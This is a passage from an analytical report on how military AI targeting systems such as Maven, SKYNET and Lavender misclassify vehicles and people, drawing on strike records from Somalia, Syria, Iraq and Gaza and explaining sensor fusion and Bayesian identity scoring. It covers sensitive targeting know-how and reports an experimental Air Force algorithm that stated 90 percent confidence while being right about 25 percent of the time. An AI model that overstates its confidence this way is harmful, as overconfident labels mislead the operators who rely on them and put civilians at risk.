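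None of these three accounts separates sensitivity from the false-positive rate or gives the mix of objects in the test, so the 60 percent figure cannot go into the formula. They also do not specify whether the software and the analysts saw the same images and had the same amount of time. The comparison still suggests that Maven's recogniser was clearly worse than trained people at naming objects in 2024, but it provides no evidence about how often either labelled a civilian vehicle as military. The figures are about two years old, so current models may do better or worse.

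Claims about the accuracy of Maven's first version vary even more. In December 2017, the project sent an algorithm to the Middle East to find objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that a week into combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* gives much lower figures. The first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an Intercept article that cites the book.

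Both could be true, since the 80 percent figure may come from scenes similar to the training footage and the lower figures from unfamiliar ones. A gap of that size would not be surprising, because Shaya's radar network lost even more accuracy when the scenes changed.

A test that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2021 compared software and people, separately and together. The algorithms alone had 44 percent precision, so more than half of their labels were wrong. People alone reached about 85 percent. When analysts used the algorithms to decide where to look, precision exceeded 95 percent, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five.

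This is the best public evidence that a poor recogniser can still be useful if people check its output. But it comes from an officer's spoken summary. He loosely described the last figure as the ability "to identify what to look for", so that figure may not measure the same thing as the other two. Analysts who look only where the software points will also miss whatever it missed, and a precision figure does not count those misses. The gain depends on analysts having the time and inclination to reject more than half of what the software shows them.

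### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then responsible for Air Force intelligence and surveillance, said that an experimental targeting algorithm was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its own estimate was 90 percent (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*).

For an operator, the algorithm's overconfidence is worse than its low accuracy. An operator who trusts the stated confidence of 90 percent expects ten errors in a hundred labels but gets 75. If each label carried roughly that confidence, a rule to ignore labels below 80 percent would have removed none of the errors. An algorithm that was right 25 percent of the time and reported 25 percent confidence could still help analysts decide where to look, because they would know to treat each label as a weak lead.

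Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on automated detection. His figures describe one experimental program, so they are not an error rate for Maven or any system in use. The Air Force was already using such software at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall said the service had in 2021 put automated target recognition algorithms into "a live operational kill chain" for the first time.

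### Newer tests and what they measure

Some newer official tests help show how far to trust AI advice on targeting, but they don't update the figures on how often a recogniser mistakes a bus for a launcher. In exercises in late 2023, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said the software "frequently fell short" of people, according to The National (2024). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers further trials of AI targeting aids, which gave some invented answers.

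A June 2025 analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools needed to systematically assess the accuracy of its AI, which is one reason good figures are scarce. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that part of the problem is technical, because formal methods and simulations can only partly assess such systems, and that the battlefield has in practice become the testing ground.

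Strike records are hard to turn into error rates. Calculating a recogniser's precision in the field would require all its original labels, including those that people rejected, and knowledge of what each object actually was. Strike records normally omit the rejected labels because they begin after people have rejected them, and what an object was is often disputed. The records also include deaths of bystanders near correctly labelled targets, which are civilian harm but not misclassification.

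### Somalia before and after Maven

The largest public comparison covers US strikes in Somalia, where American forces have fought the armed group al-Shabaab for well over a decade. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces operated. Its models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they should have been better suited to the landscape there than to most others. Those running the programme also seem to have seen the country as a place to experiment. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

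Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it, using strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's version, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
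| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the 153 later strikes had still killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, they would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

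The difference in the share of harmful strikes between the two periods is weak evidence of a real change. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true share had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes changed in the same year, which is the strongest reason to doubt that Maven was to blame. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. By Bot Mutiny's account, the earlier rules also required near certainty that the target was present. A force that no longer has to meet either standard will attack more often and on weaker evidence, whether or not it uses a recogniser.

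The designation came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes nine months under the looser rules. A comparison that started in March 2017 might look quite different. The Intercept's article also reports that, around that time, officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and the military made more use of private contractors.

Other evidence makes the rules a plausible explanation. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 US and coalition operations in those countries between 2007 and May 2025, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much harm commanders could accept, and it found that night attacks did the most damage. But it also drew on Airwars data and did not randomly assign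 rules to strikes, so it cannot show how much of the Somali increase came from the rules either.

One strike from the "after" period shows how a false label can arise from human judgment. In 2018, a secret US task force in Somalia killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult man. The Pentagon's investigation, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the task force had followed standard procedures under the loosened rules. Recognition software does not appear among the main findings that The Intercept lists. The military had first announced that the strike killed five "terrorists". The Intercept (2019) cites experts who thought that relaxed standards could lead the military to count civilians as combatants.

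Estimates of the total harm vary widely depending on who is counting. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths, using only incidents that the United States has confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The United States has confirmed five deaths. Including every local allegation raises the range to 244 to 407. The four-year comparison has a minimum of 104 deaths, more than Airwars' low estimate of 91 for all years, presumably because it includes less well supported reports. Local investigation can also find deaths missing from official counts. Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*.

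The rise has at least three possible explanations. Looser rules may have allowed more strikes. Maven may have found more real targets, which would also mean more strikes and more bystanders at risk. Or Maven may have given commanders more false labels. Only the last is misclassification, and the totals would look much the same in all three cases. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

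The article also states that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to Palantir, whose spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. But the same comparison could not have detected a benefit, since looser rules might have hidden it. These data therefore do not test the possibility that AI could protect civilians, which *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explored.

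A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months. Outsiders now have less data for such a comparison. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although the number of strikes reached a record in 2026.

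### The Barisha strike of 2019

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home after the three had finished a day's work at an olive press. US helicopters attacked the car. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

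Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Manson's account with what Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR. Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

On this account, the recogniser correctly reported a vehicle. If the men were labourers, as Barakat says, the error was treating the car as a threat. Shabibi's account does not show whether the software reported anything beyond "vehicle", such as a hostile identity, or whether the commander judged the car hostile from its position and direction during a raid. The case therefore belongs with those where the evidence does not show the source of the error, although it seems unlikely that the recogniser assigned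 the wrong class.

Maven may still have contributed to the deaths. If the software had missed the car, as the observers did, the commander might never have ordered the attack. A test would count the detection as a success, and more sensitive software would make more detections like it. Better recognition therefore may not reduce civilian deaths.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review that it opened after an NPR investigation. The connection between Maven and his injuries depends on whether the vehicle in Manson's account is the same as the one in Barakat's. This is plausible given the time and place, but no published US finding confirms it.

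### The al-Qaim strike of 2024

The United States has acknowledged killing a civilian at al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, but AI's role in the strike is even less certain. On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three American service members. The civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, was a 20-year-old construction student who had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead. His brother says a missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him.

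Later that month, Moore told Bloomberg that CENTCOM had been using computer vision to find possible threats. Her remarks were the strongest known confirmation that the US military had used AI to identify targets it then hit, according to BNN Bloomberg. She also said that AI had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. The National reported her saying that Maven only suggested possible targets and did not verify them, and that a person checked every step that involved AI. Her impression was that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off", but this is not a measured rate of catching errors.

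Airwars and The Independent linked her statement to al-Rawi's death and suggested that he was the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. In late 2024, the US military accepted that two civilian deaths from the strikes were "more likely than not", though Airwars notes that the military's report did not distinguish al-Qaim from an incident in Syria on the same day. A January 2025 letter offered the family condolences and named al-Rawi. A Pentagon report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one adult man.

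Airwars lists up to three civilians killed and up to 15 wounded in the incident. Most local sources said that al-Rawi and another named man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, belonged to no armed group, but one listed both as "martyrs" of a militia brigade, so Airwars counted them only in its maximum estimate. The later US letter makes al-Rawi's civilian status hard to dispute.

The claim that AI was involved depends on his having died in the operation that Moore described. When Airwars and The Independent asked, CENTCOM first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that Moore meant. Both statements could be literally true if the investigators had no record of which software contributed to a target, although Airwars treats them as contradictory. In that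 case, the investigation's failure to find any indication of AI would not be evidence that AI played no part.

CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate. That finding is consistent with either a false label that passed every check or a correctly chosen target with a bystander whom nobody saw. In the second case, al-Rawi's death would be a failure of precaution or bad luck rather than the result of a false label. CENTCOM listed the night's targets as command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities, and a parked car is not obviously any of these. The military also attributed some of the damage at al-Qaim to a secondary explosion after the strike. Neither Airwars nor The Independent establishes what the missile was aimed at, so the case is not a proven error by a recogniser, an analyst or a database.

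Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that CENTCOM's answer implied it could not trace the information behind its choice of target. The existing reviews would not reveal that information either. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they cover whether a strike hurt civilians, but not the technology that helped select the target.

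## How people and groups are labelled as targets from their behaviour and data

A camera above al-Qaim could have shown that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a young man standing outside at night, but not whether he belonged to an armed group. Recognition software can compare a tank's outline with those of other tanks, but an off-duty militiaman looks the same as his neighbour. Whether a man is a fighter depends on whether he has joined an armed group and what he does for it.

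Uniforms distinguish fighters from civilians, but many armed groups don't wear them. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) points out that developers then have to build target profiles from assumptions about how an enemy behaves. They use proxies, which are facts that are easier to collect than membership of an armed group and that they expect group members to share. The table lists some that Israeli intelligence sources have described or that Bruun and Bo use as examples.

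| Proxy | Why it may suggest membership | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| In a chat group with a known militant | Members coordinate there | Relatives, neighbours, journalists |
| Changes phones often | Avoiding surveillance | Anyone who loses, sells or lends a phone |
| Changes address often | Hiding | Displaced families |
| Uses prepaid phone cards | Staying anonymous | Migrant workers |
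| Carries a rifle in a group of men | An armed unit | Hunters, guests at a celebration |
| Adult and male | Most fighters are men | All other adult men |

Software that scores people on proxies drawn from their behaviour and data works mainly on records and intercepted messages and does not have to find an object in an image, so it is not ATR. But its output can lead to the same target lists, and marking a civilian as a militant is a misclassification, just as marking a bus as a launcher is.

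### Signature strikes and SKYNET

By the late 2000s, the United States was using signature strikes, in which the attacker does not know who the target is and relies on a pattern of behaviour, such as armed men driving towards a border, as a proxy. The CIA carried out many of these strikes in Pakistan. *Bias in Military AI* (2024), a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets, for which it cites research on signature strikes.

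In 2012 the New York Times reported that US officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved otherwise. This method hides mistakes because it records a farmer killed in error as a fighter. If a developer later trains software on those records, the training data will label the farmer's behaviour as that of a fighter.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, tried to automate part of the search with SKYNET. This software looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the call and travel records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan, according to NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. The NSA claimed in the slides that the false-positive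 rate was as low as 0.008 percent, at a setting that missed half the couriers. On 55 million phones, that rate would still produce about 4,400 false matches. The slides do not show that anyone ordered a strike because of a score.

### From known members to a list of names

The best documented recent system is Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Technical details come from a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. It works in roughly these steps:

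1. Analysts supply examples of people they believe to be members of an armed group.
2. Developers choose features to compare, such as contacts and changes of phone. The software may also find features of its own.
3. The software scores the rest of the population by similarity to the examples.
4. Officers set a cut-off.
5. Everyone above the cut-off goes on a list, which analysts may then check.

In positive-unlabelled learning, the software has examples of known members of an armed group and a much larger number of unclassified people, but no confirmed civilians. It cannot treat all the unclassified people as civilians, because some are members whom intelligence analysts have not yet identified.

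There is a standard correction for this. Let g be the software's estimate of the chance that a person is a member whom analysts have already labelled, and let c be the share of all members whom they have labelled. If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, then:

probability of membership = g / c

Suppose g is 0.15 for a man. The probability that he is a member is 75 percent if analysts have labelled one member in five, but 30 percent if they have labelled half. They cannot calculate this fraction, c, without knowing how many members there are, which is part of what they are trying to find out. The public accounts do not establish whether Lavender uses this correction.

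The labelled members are also unlikely to be a random sample. Intelligence services know most about commanders, people they have arrested and people who talk a lot on the phone. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas operatives before the war. If most of the examples were commanders, the software would have learned commanders' habits and then looked for those habits among foot soldiers and civilians.

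### A loose definition of membership

Hamas has governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so its payroll has included police officers and clerks. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and other employees of the Internal Security Ministry. He objected that the software would learn the communication patterns of people with civilian jobs and so pick out more civilians. An ordinary rescue worker makes many short calls to officials and moves towards places that have just been bombed. If this behaviour is labelled as a militant's in the training data, other rescue workers will score highly even if they have never met a militant.

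Human Rights Watch also worries about official definitions, because the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and detained people for belonging to them. There is no evidence that Lavender's training examples included such people, but if they did, the software could reproduce the military's definition correctly and still mark people who are not lawful targets.

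### Features that civilians share

According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. Relatives are particularly hard to distinguish from members because the family relationship alone gives them several features in common.

Suppose 1 in 100 men in a town is a member. Members are six times as likely as other men to share a chat group with a known militant, six times as likely to phone one and six times as likely to have one in the family. A program that treats these as three independent clues multiplies the odds by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 216 to 99, a probability of 69 percent. But a militant's brother has all three features simply because he is a relative. If the three features amount to one clue, the odds are 6 to 99 and the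 probability is under 6 percent. Better software can account for the overlap if the data contain enough relatives, but it still cannot determine whether an unclassified brother is a civilian or an undiscovered member.

War also changes how well a feature identifies members of an armed group. If 60 percent of members and 10 percent of other people change phones every few months in peacetime, a change of phone multiplies the odds of membership by six. Once bombing has displaced most of the population, perhaps 60 percent of both groups change phones, and the feature no longer distinguishes them. Software that still uses the peacetime weight will raise the scores of civilians who have replaced lost phones.

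A different error can occur when people share a phone or pass it on. The software scores activity on a phone number, and a record links that number to a person. If a militant gives his phone to his son, the score may be right for the militant, but the record now leads to the wrong man. Retraining the software would not remove this error, because it is in the record.

### Lowering the cut-off

The officer quoted as B. told +972 that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, because commanders kept demanding more. He said that when the army broadened its definition of an operative, the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

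Lowering the cut-off makes the list longer and, as with a recogniser's threshold, increases the share of labels that are false. An error rate that analysts measured on the shorter list will therefore be too low for the longer one.

### Reports and denials about Lavender

According to +972, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 percent correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A source identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to check whether the voice on the phone was a man's. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target entered his family home. Two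 sources said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, so a false label could put a whole household at risk.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this. In a statement published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. In a longer explanation, since updated, it added that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target (IDF, 2024).

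Most of the evidence suggests that Lavender scores people, contrary to the military's account. The Unit 8200 officer who gave the 2023 presentation said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The Washington Post reported 14 months into the war that, according to three people familiar with the systems, Lavender estimated how likely each person was to be a militant. An intelligence officer described a similar score to the Associated Press in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of these anonymous sources may be the same people, but the presentation is independent of them.

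The evidence about review is more mixed. The IDF's statements mostly describe its rules, which do not show what officers did in October 2023. The Post's sources said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. Both claims support +972's account. But the Post also found that vetting recommended targets could take from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second check was not universal.

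The time needed to check names helps explain the pressure to cut checks. At five hours each, checking 37,000 names would take 185,000 hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If all of them had worked on nothing else for 12 hours a day, they would have needed about seven weeks. At 20 seconds per name, they would have finished the list in about 40 minutes.

+972's sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks in, and another source said the tracking programs received tens of thousands of names a few weeks later. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think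 tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the systems.

### What 10 percent of 37,000 means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 labels were false, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That is about one in 600 of the people among Gaza's 2.3 million residents who were not members, so a developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent, although precision would be only 90 percent.

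A sample of several hundred gives only a rough estimate. If analysts checked 300 names, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The number of false labels could then be between about 2,400 and 5,000. That range accounts only for sampling error, and the reported check has other problems that a larger sample would not fix.

+972 describes what the check measured in two ways. In one passage it is affiliation with Hamas, and in another the 10 percent are people outside Hamas's military wing. If the check measured affiliation, a police officer on the list could count as a correct result. As a hypothetical example, if 15 of every 90 names that analysts judged correct belonged to police or civil defence workers, 25 percent of the list, or 9,250 people, would not be fighters. The sources' complaints about the definition make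 an adjustment of this kind reasonable, although the 15 is invented.

The staff who checked the names presumably used the same intelligence files as the software. If a file linked a phone to the wrong man, the checker could easily have repeated the mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from operatives who had passed their phones to a son, a brother or someone unconnected. Checking whether the named operative belonged to Hamas would not reveal that another man was carrying his phone.

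The error rate also depends on the cut-off, because 37,000 was a peak and the sample may have come from a shorter list. No public evidence gives the real figures, but suppose the sample came from a list of 15,000 names that was 90 percent correct, and a lower cut-off then added 22,000 names that were 60 percent correct. The full list would contain 10,300 false labels, an error rate of 28 percent.

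These calculations count labels rather than deaths. Nobody has published how many people on the list of 37,000 the army attacked, and false labels could have been more or less common among those attacked than on the whole list. The check for a male voice would have caught some errors involving women, but it could not detect that a man was a civilian. The sample also doesn't show how many real members Lavender missed.

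### Wrong files and wrong translations

A February 2025 Associated Press report, based partly on interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army, describes a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence. An intelligence officer said it was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students from one part of Gaza. He said the students could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake.

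This example comes from one unnamed officer, who described a near miss. He did not say that the army put 1,000 students on a target list or attacked any of them. The AP writes that "the system" misidentified the list, but the public account doesn't show whether the scoring software made the error or a person or another program gave it a profile with the wrong file attached.

The same officer said translation software had chosen the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. He was there by chance, and said the error could have added people who were discussing payments to target lists. The military requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review such translations, but the person checking this one did not notice the error at first. The officer who described the error also said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on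 wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the AP gives no details of any resulting strike.

Slang and code words make it harder for software to identify militants from their conversations. The Post reports that Hamas members often said "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not tell these conversations from those about fruit. An internal audit also found that some of the military's Arabic-language systems failed to interpret important slang. Such errors may make a grocer look suspicious or cause the software to miss a militant who uses a new code word.

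Facial recognition can correctly identify a person without showing whether he is still a member of an armed group. According to the Post, soldiers used it to compare photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

A system can also label a building as a target because of a person connected to it. Israel has a second system, Habsora or "the Gospel", that suggests buildings and other physical targets. A soldier told the AP that AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even if the owner lives elsewhere, so someone has to confirm who is inside before an attack.

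In November 2023, an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon hit a car in which Hoda Hijazi was driving her mother and three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14, away from the fighting. Only Hijazi survived. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had probably pinpointed a residence and that other intelligence could have placed a person there before the car left. He said earlier information might have flagged the wrong house, or the attackers might have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source confirmed the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target. The evidence does not show whether the error came from software, a record or the people watching the car.

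### Bias against groups

Errors of this kind affect some groups more than others. SIPRI uses "bias" to mean a systematic and unfair tendency for or against certain groups. Blanchard and Bruun trace it to three main sources: society, the processing of data and development of algorithms, and the way people use the system. The reported check that a target was male is an example of the third. Even if Lavender had misidentified as many women as men, the check would have removed most of the women and left the men as targets.

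Sex and age are tempting proxies because they carry some information about who is a fighter. If Gaza had 30,000 fighters, all of them among about 600,000 adult men, a randomly chosen resident would have a 1.3 percent chance of being a fighter, and a randomly chosen adult man would have a 5 percent chance. The man would be about four times as likely to be a fighter, but 95 percent of adult men would not be fighters.

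Bruun and Bo summarise SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report that drew on interviews and an expert workshop. They argue that debates about military AI focus on sex and race and neglect disability, age, class, language and culture. In one hypothetical example, a system that treats prepaid phone cards as suspicious would mark migrant workers more often than other civilians, even if it held no data on nationality. In another, a system trained on few examples of local religious gatherings might label a peaceful one as a temporary command centre. Bruun and Bo do not give error rates by group for any fielded system.

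A detector can also miss civilians altogether. People in wheelchairs may be rare in the images that developers use to train it, so a program that estimates how many civilians are near a target may fail to count them. The overall detection rate would hardly show this. If the detector finds 95 percent of other people but only half of wheelchair users, who make up 1 percent of the population, its overall rate is 94.6 percent.

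The Post describes a method in Gaza that could have undercounted children in the same way. A soldier said his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a planned attack on about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower, treated that as the number of people present and divided it by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the display showed green, and a commander could consider the strike. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was switched off or out of power.

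Suppose 500 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there. Of those 500, 250 are children without phones and 100 are adults who can't power their phones. The tower detects the remaining 150 phones, so the software reports 15 percent occupancy and shows the district as green, although actual occupancy is 50 percent. If more of the remaining residents were children, the reported figure would be even lower.

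## How separate reports become one symbol on the shared picture

Software usually combines a label from a recogniser or a scoring program with radar tracks, radio intercepts, database records and reports from people, and the commander sees the result as one symbol. The software aligns the reports in time and place, matches them to tracks, combines the evidence about identity, chooses a category and sends it to other commands.

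Most public documents about this process deal with aircraft. In 2000 the US armed forces set up a joint programme for a Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP), the part of the COP that covers aircraft and missiles. Fairbairn's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)* (2006) states the programme's goal that each object must have "one, and only one, track identifier", which lets all units file what they learn about an aircraft under the same number. Similar methods work for trucks and ships, but ground vehicles stop, hide and bunch together more than aircraft do, which probably makes them harder to track.

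### Alignment in time and place

Two sensors that detect the same truck will report different positions unless their clocks and coordinates agree. A truck travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres every second, so if one sensor's clock is 30 seconds slow, the two reports will be 600 metres apart. Software therefore converts all reports to one grid and one clock, and moves older positions forward along the object's course.

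A radar slightly misaligned with true north also reports every object in the wrong place, and the error grows with distance. In *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, a Marine officer's study of US air defence, Masinsin (2000) considers this the most fundamental reason why one aircraft appears as two tracks. Masinsin estimates that a misalignment of a few milliradians produces an error of tens of kilometres at long range, but this estimate is too high. Three milliradians, or about 0.17 degrees, displaces an aircraft 300 kilometres away by about 900 metres, which is still enough to split it into two tracks or show it in the same place as a neighbouring aircraft.

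The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) lists network delay as another cause of position error. It treats position accuracy as the central factor in whether two nearby objects swap track numbers and identities.

### Matching reports to tracks

When a new report arrives, the software predicts where each tracked object should be and looks for a prediction that matches the reported position. How closely they must match depends on the uncertainty of both positions. If the prediction has a standard error of σ₁, the report has a standard error of σ₂, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the distance between them is √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

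Suppose a rocket launcher and a civilian lorry are driving along the same road, and the position of each is tracked with a standard error of 30 metres. A drone detects the launcher and labels it correctly, but measures its position with a standard error of 40 metres. The combined standard error is √(30² + 40²), or 50 metres. The detection lies 90 metres from the launcher's predicted position and 60 metres from the lorry's, or 1.8 and 1.2 standard errors, so both are plausible matches. A program that picks the nearest track will attach the label "rocket launcher" to the lorry.

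Better trackers compare all the possible pairings of reports and tracks at once, or keep several open until later reports show which is right. If no track fits a report, the software starts a new one. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes command software that Airbus built for naval and ground forces. For many sensors, this software makes a final yes-or-no decision about whether a report matches an object. Designers can give less weight to evidence from a poor match, but the later steps still treat the report as belonging to that object.

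### Combining the evidence about identity

The usual way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule, the odds calculation already used for a single recogniser:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the contact is hostile, divided by the probability of getting it if the contact isn't.

If one contact in ten in an area is hostile, the starting odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 9. A receiver picks up a radar signal from one contact and reports a type of radar that enemy aircraft carry. It reports this type for 60 percent of hostile contacts and 10 percent of the others, so the report is six times as likely if the contact is hostile. The odds become 6 to 9, which is a 40 percent probability that the contact is hostile.

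A camera then supplies a second report, which is also six times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is not, and whose errors are independent of the receiver's. The odds that the contact is hostile rise to 36 to 9, a probability of 80 percent. If the base rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the same two reports would raise the probability to 27 percent.

NATO's standard for this kind of calculation, *STANAG 4162* (2009), covers the Identification Data Combining Process. In Bodenmüller's account, the software turns each sensor's output into a set of likelihoods, multiplies them and applies a "force mix ratio", which is the expected mix of friendly, enemy and non-aligned objects in the area. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, describe a prototype that they installed in a German air control centre. Their multiplication relies on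 conditional independence, which means that once the true identity is fixed, one source's report must not make another's any more or less likely. They found that live data did not behave as the specifications had led them to expect.

Bodenmüller's software takes ATR output directly, because the recogniser already produces a percentage for each class. Any overconfidence in those percentages carries into the fused result. The crop sprayer that scored 97.6 percent for "launcher" and 1.8 percent for "tank" would count as evidence more than 50 times stronger for a launcher than for a tank. Because of military secrecy, Bodenmüller could not publish significant results and reports only that the identifications met operators' expectations. This does not establish how often the software was right, since operators can expect the wrong thing.

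The calculation also goes wrong when the true answer is missing from the list. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) illustrates this with a patient who sees two doctors. One is 99 percent sure of a migraine, the other is 99 percent sure of an allergy, and each gives a stroke 1 percent. Standard methods multiply the two doctors' figures for each diagnosis. Migraine and allergy both come to zero, so the stroke is scaled up to 100 percent. Farrell's method leaves the stroke at 0.01 percent and assigns the other 99.99 percent to "none of these". In a war zone, that could mean a type of object that the software doesn't include.

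The example produces 100 percent for a stroke only because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given it just 0.1 percent, and correspondingly less to his own, the standard method would have put the probability of a stroke at about 5 percent. Designers can therefore prevent the most absurd results by avoiding zeros, without changing methods, but the software still could not output "none of these" unless they added it as a class.

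### Double counting

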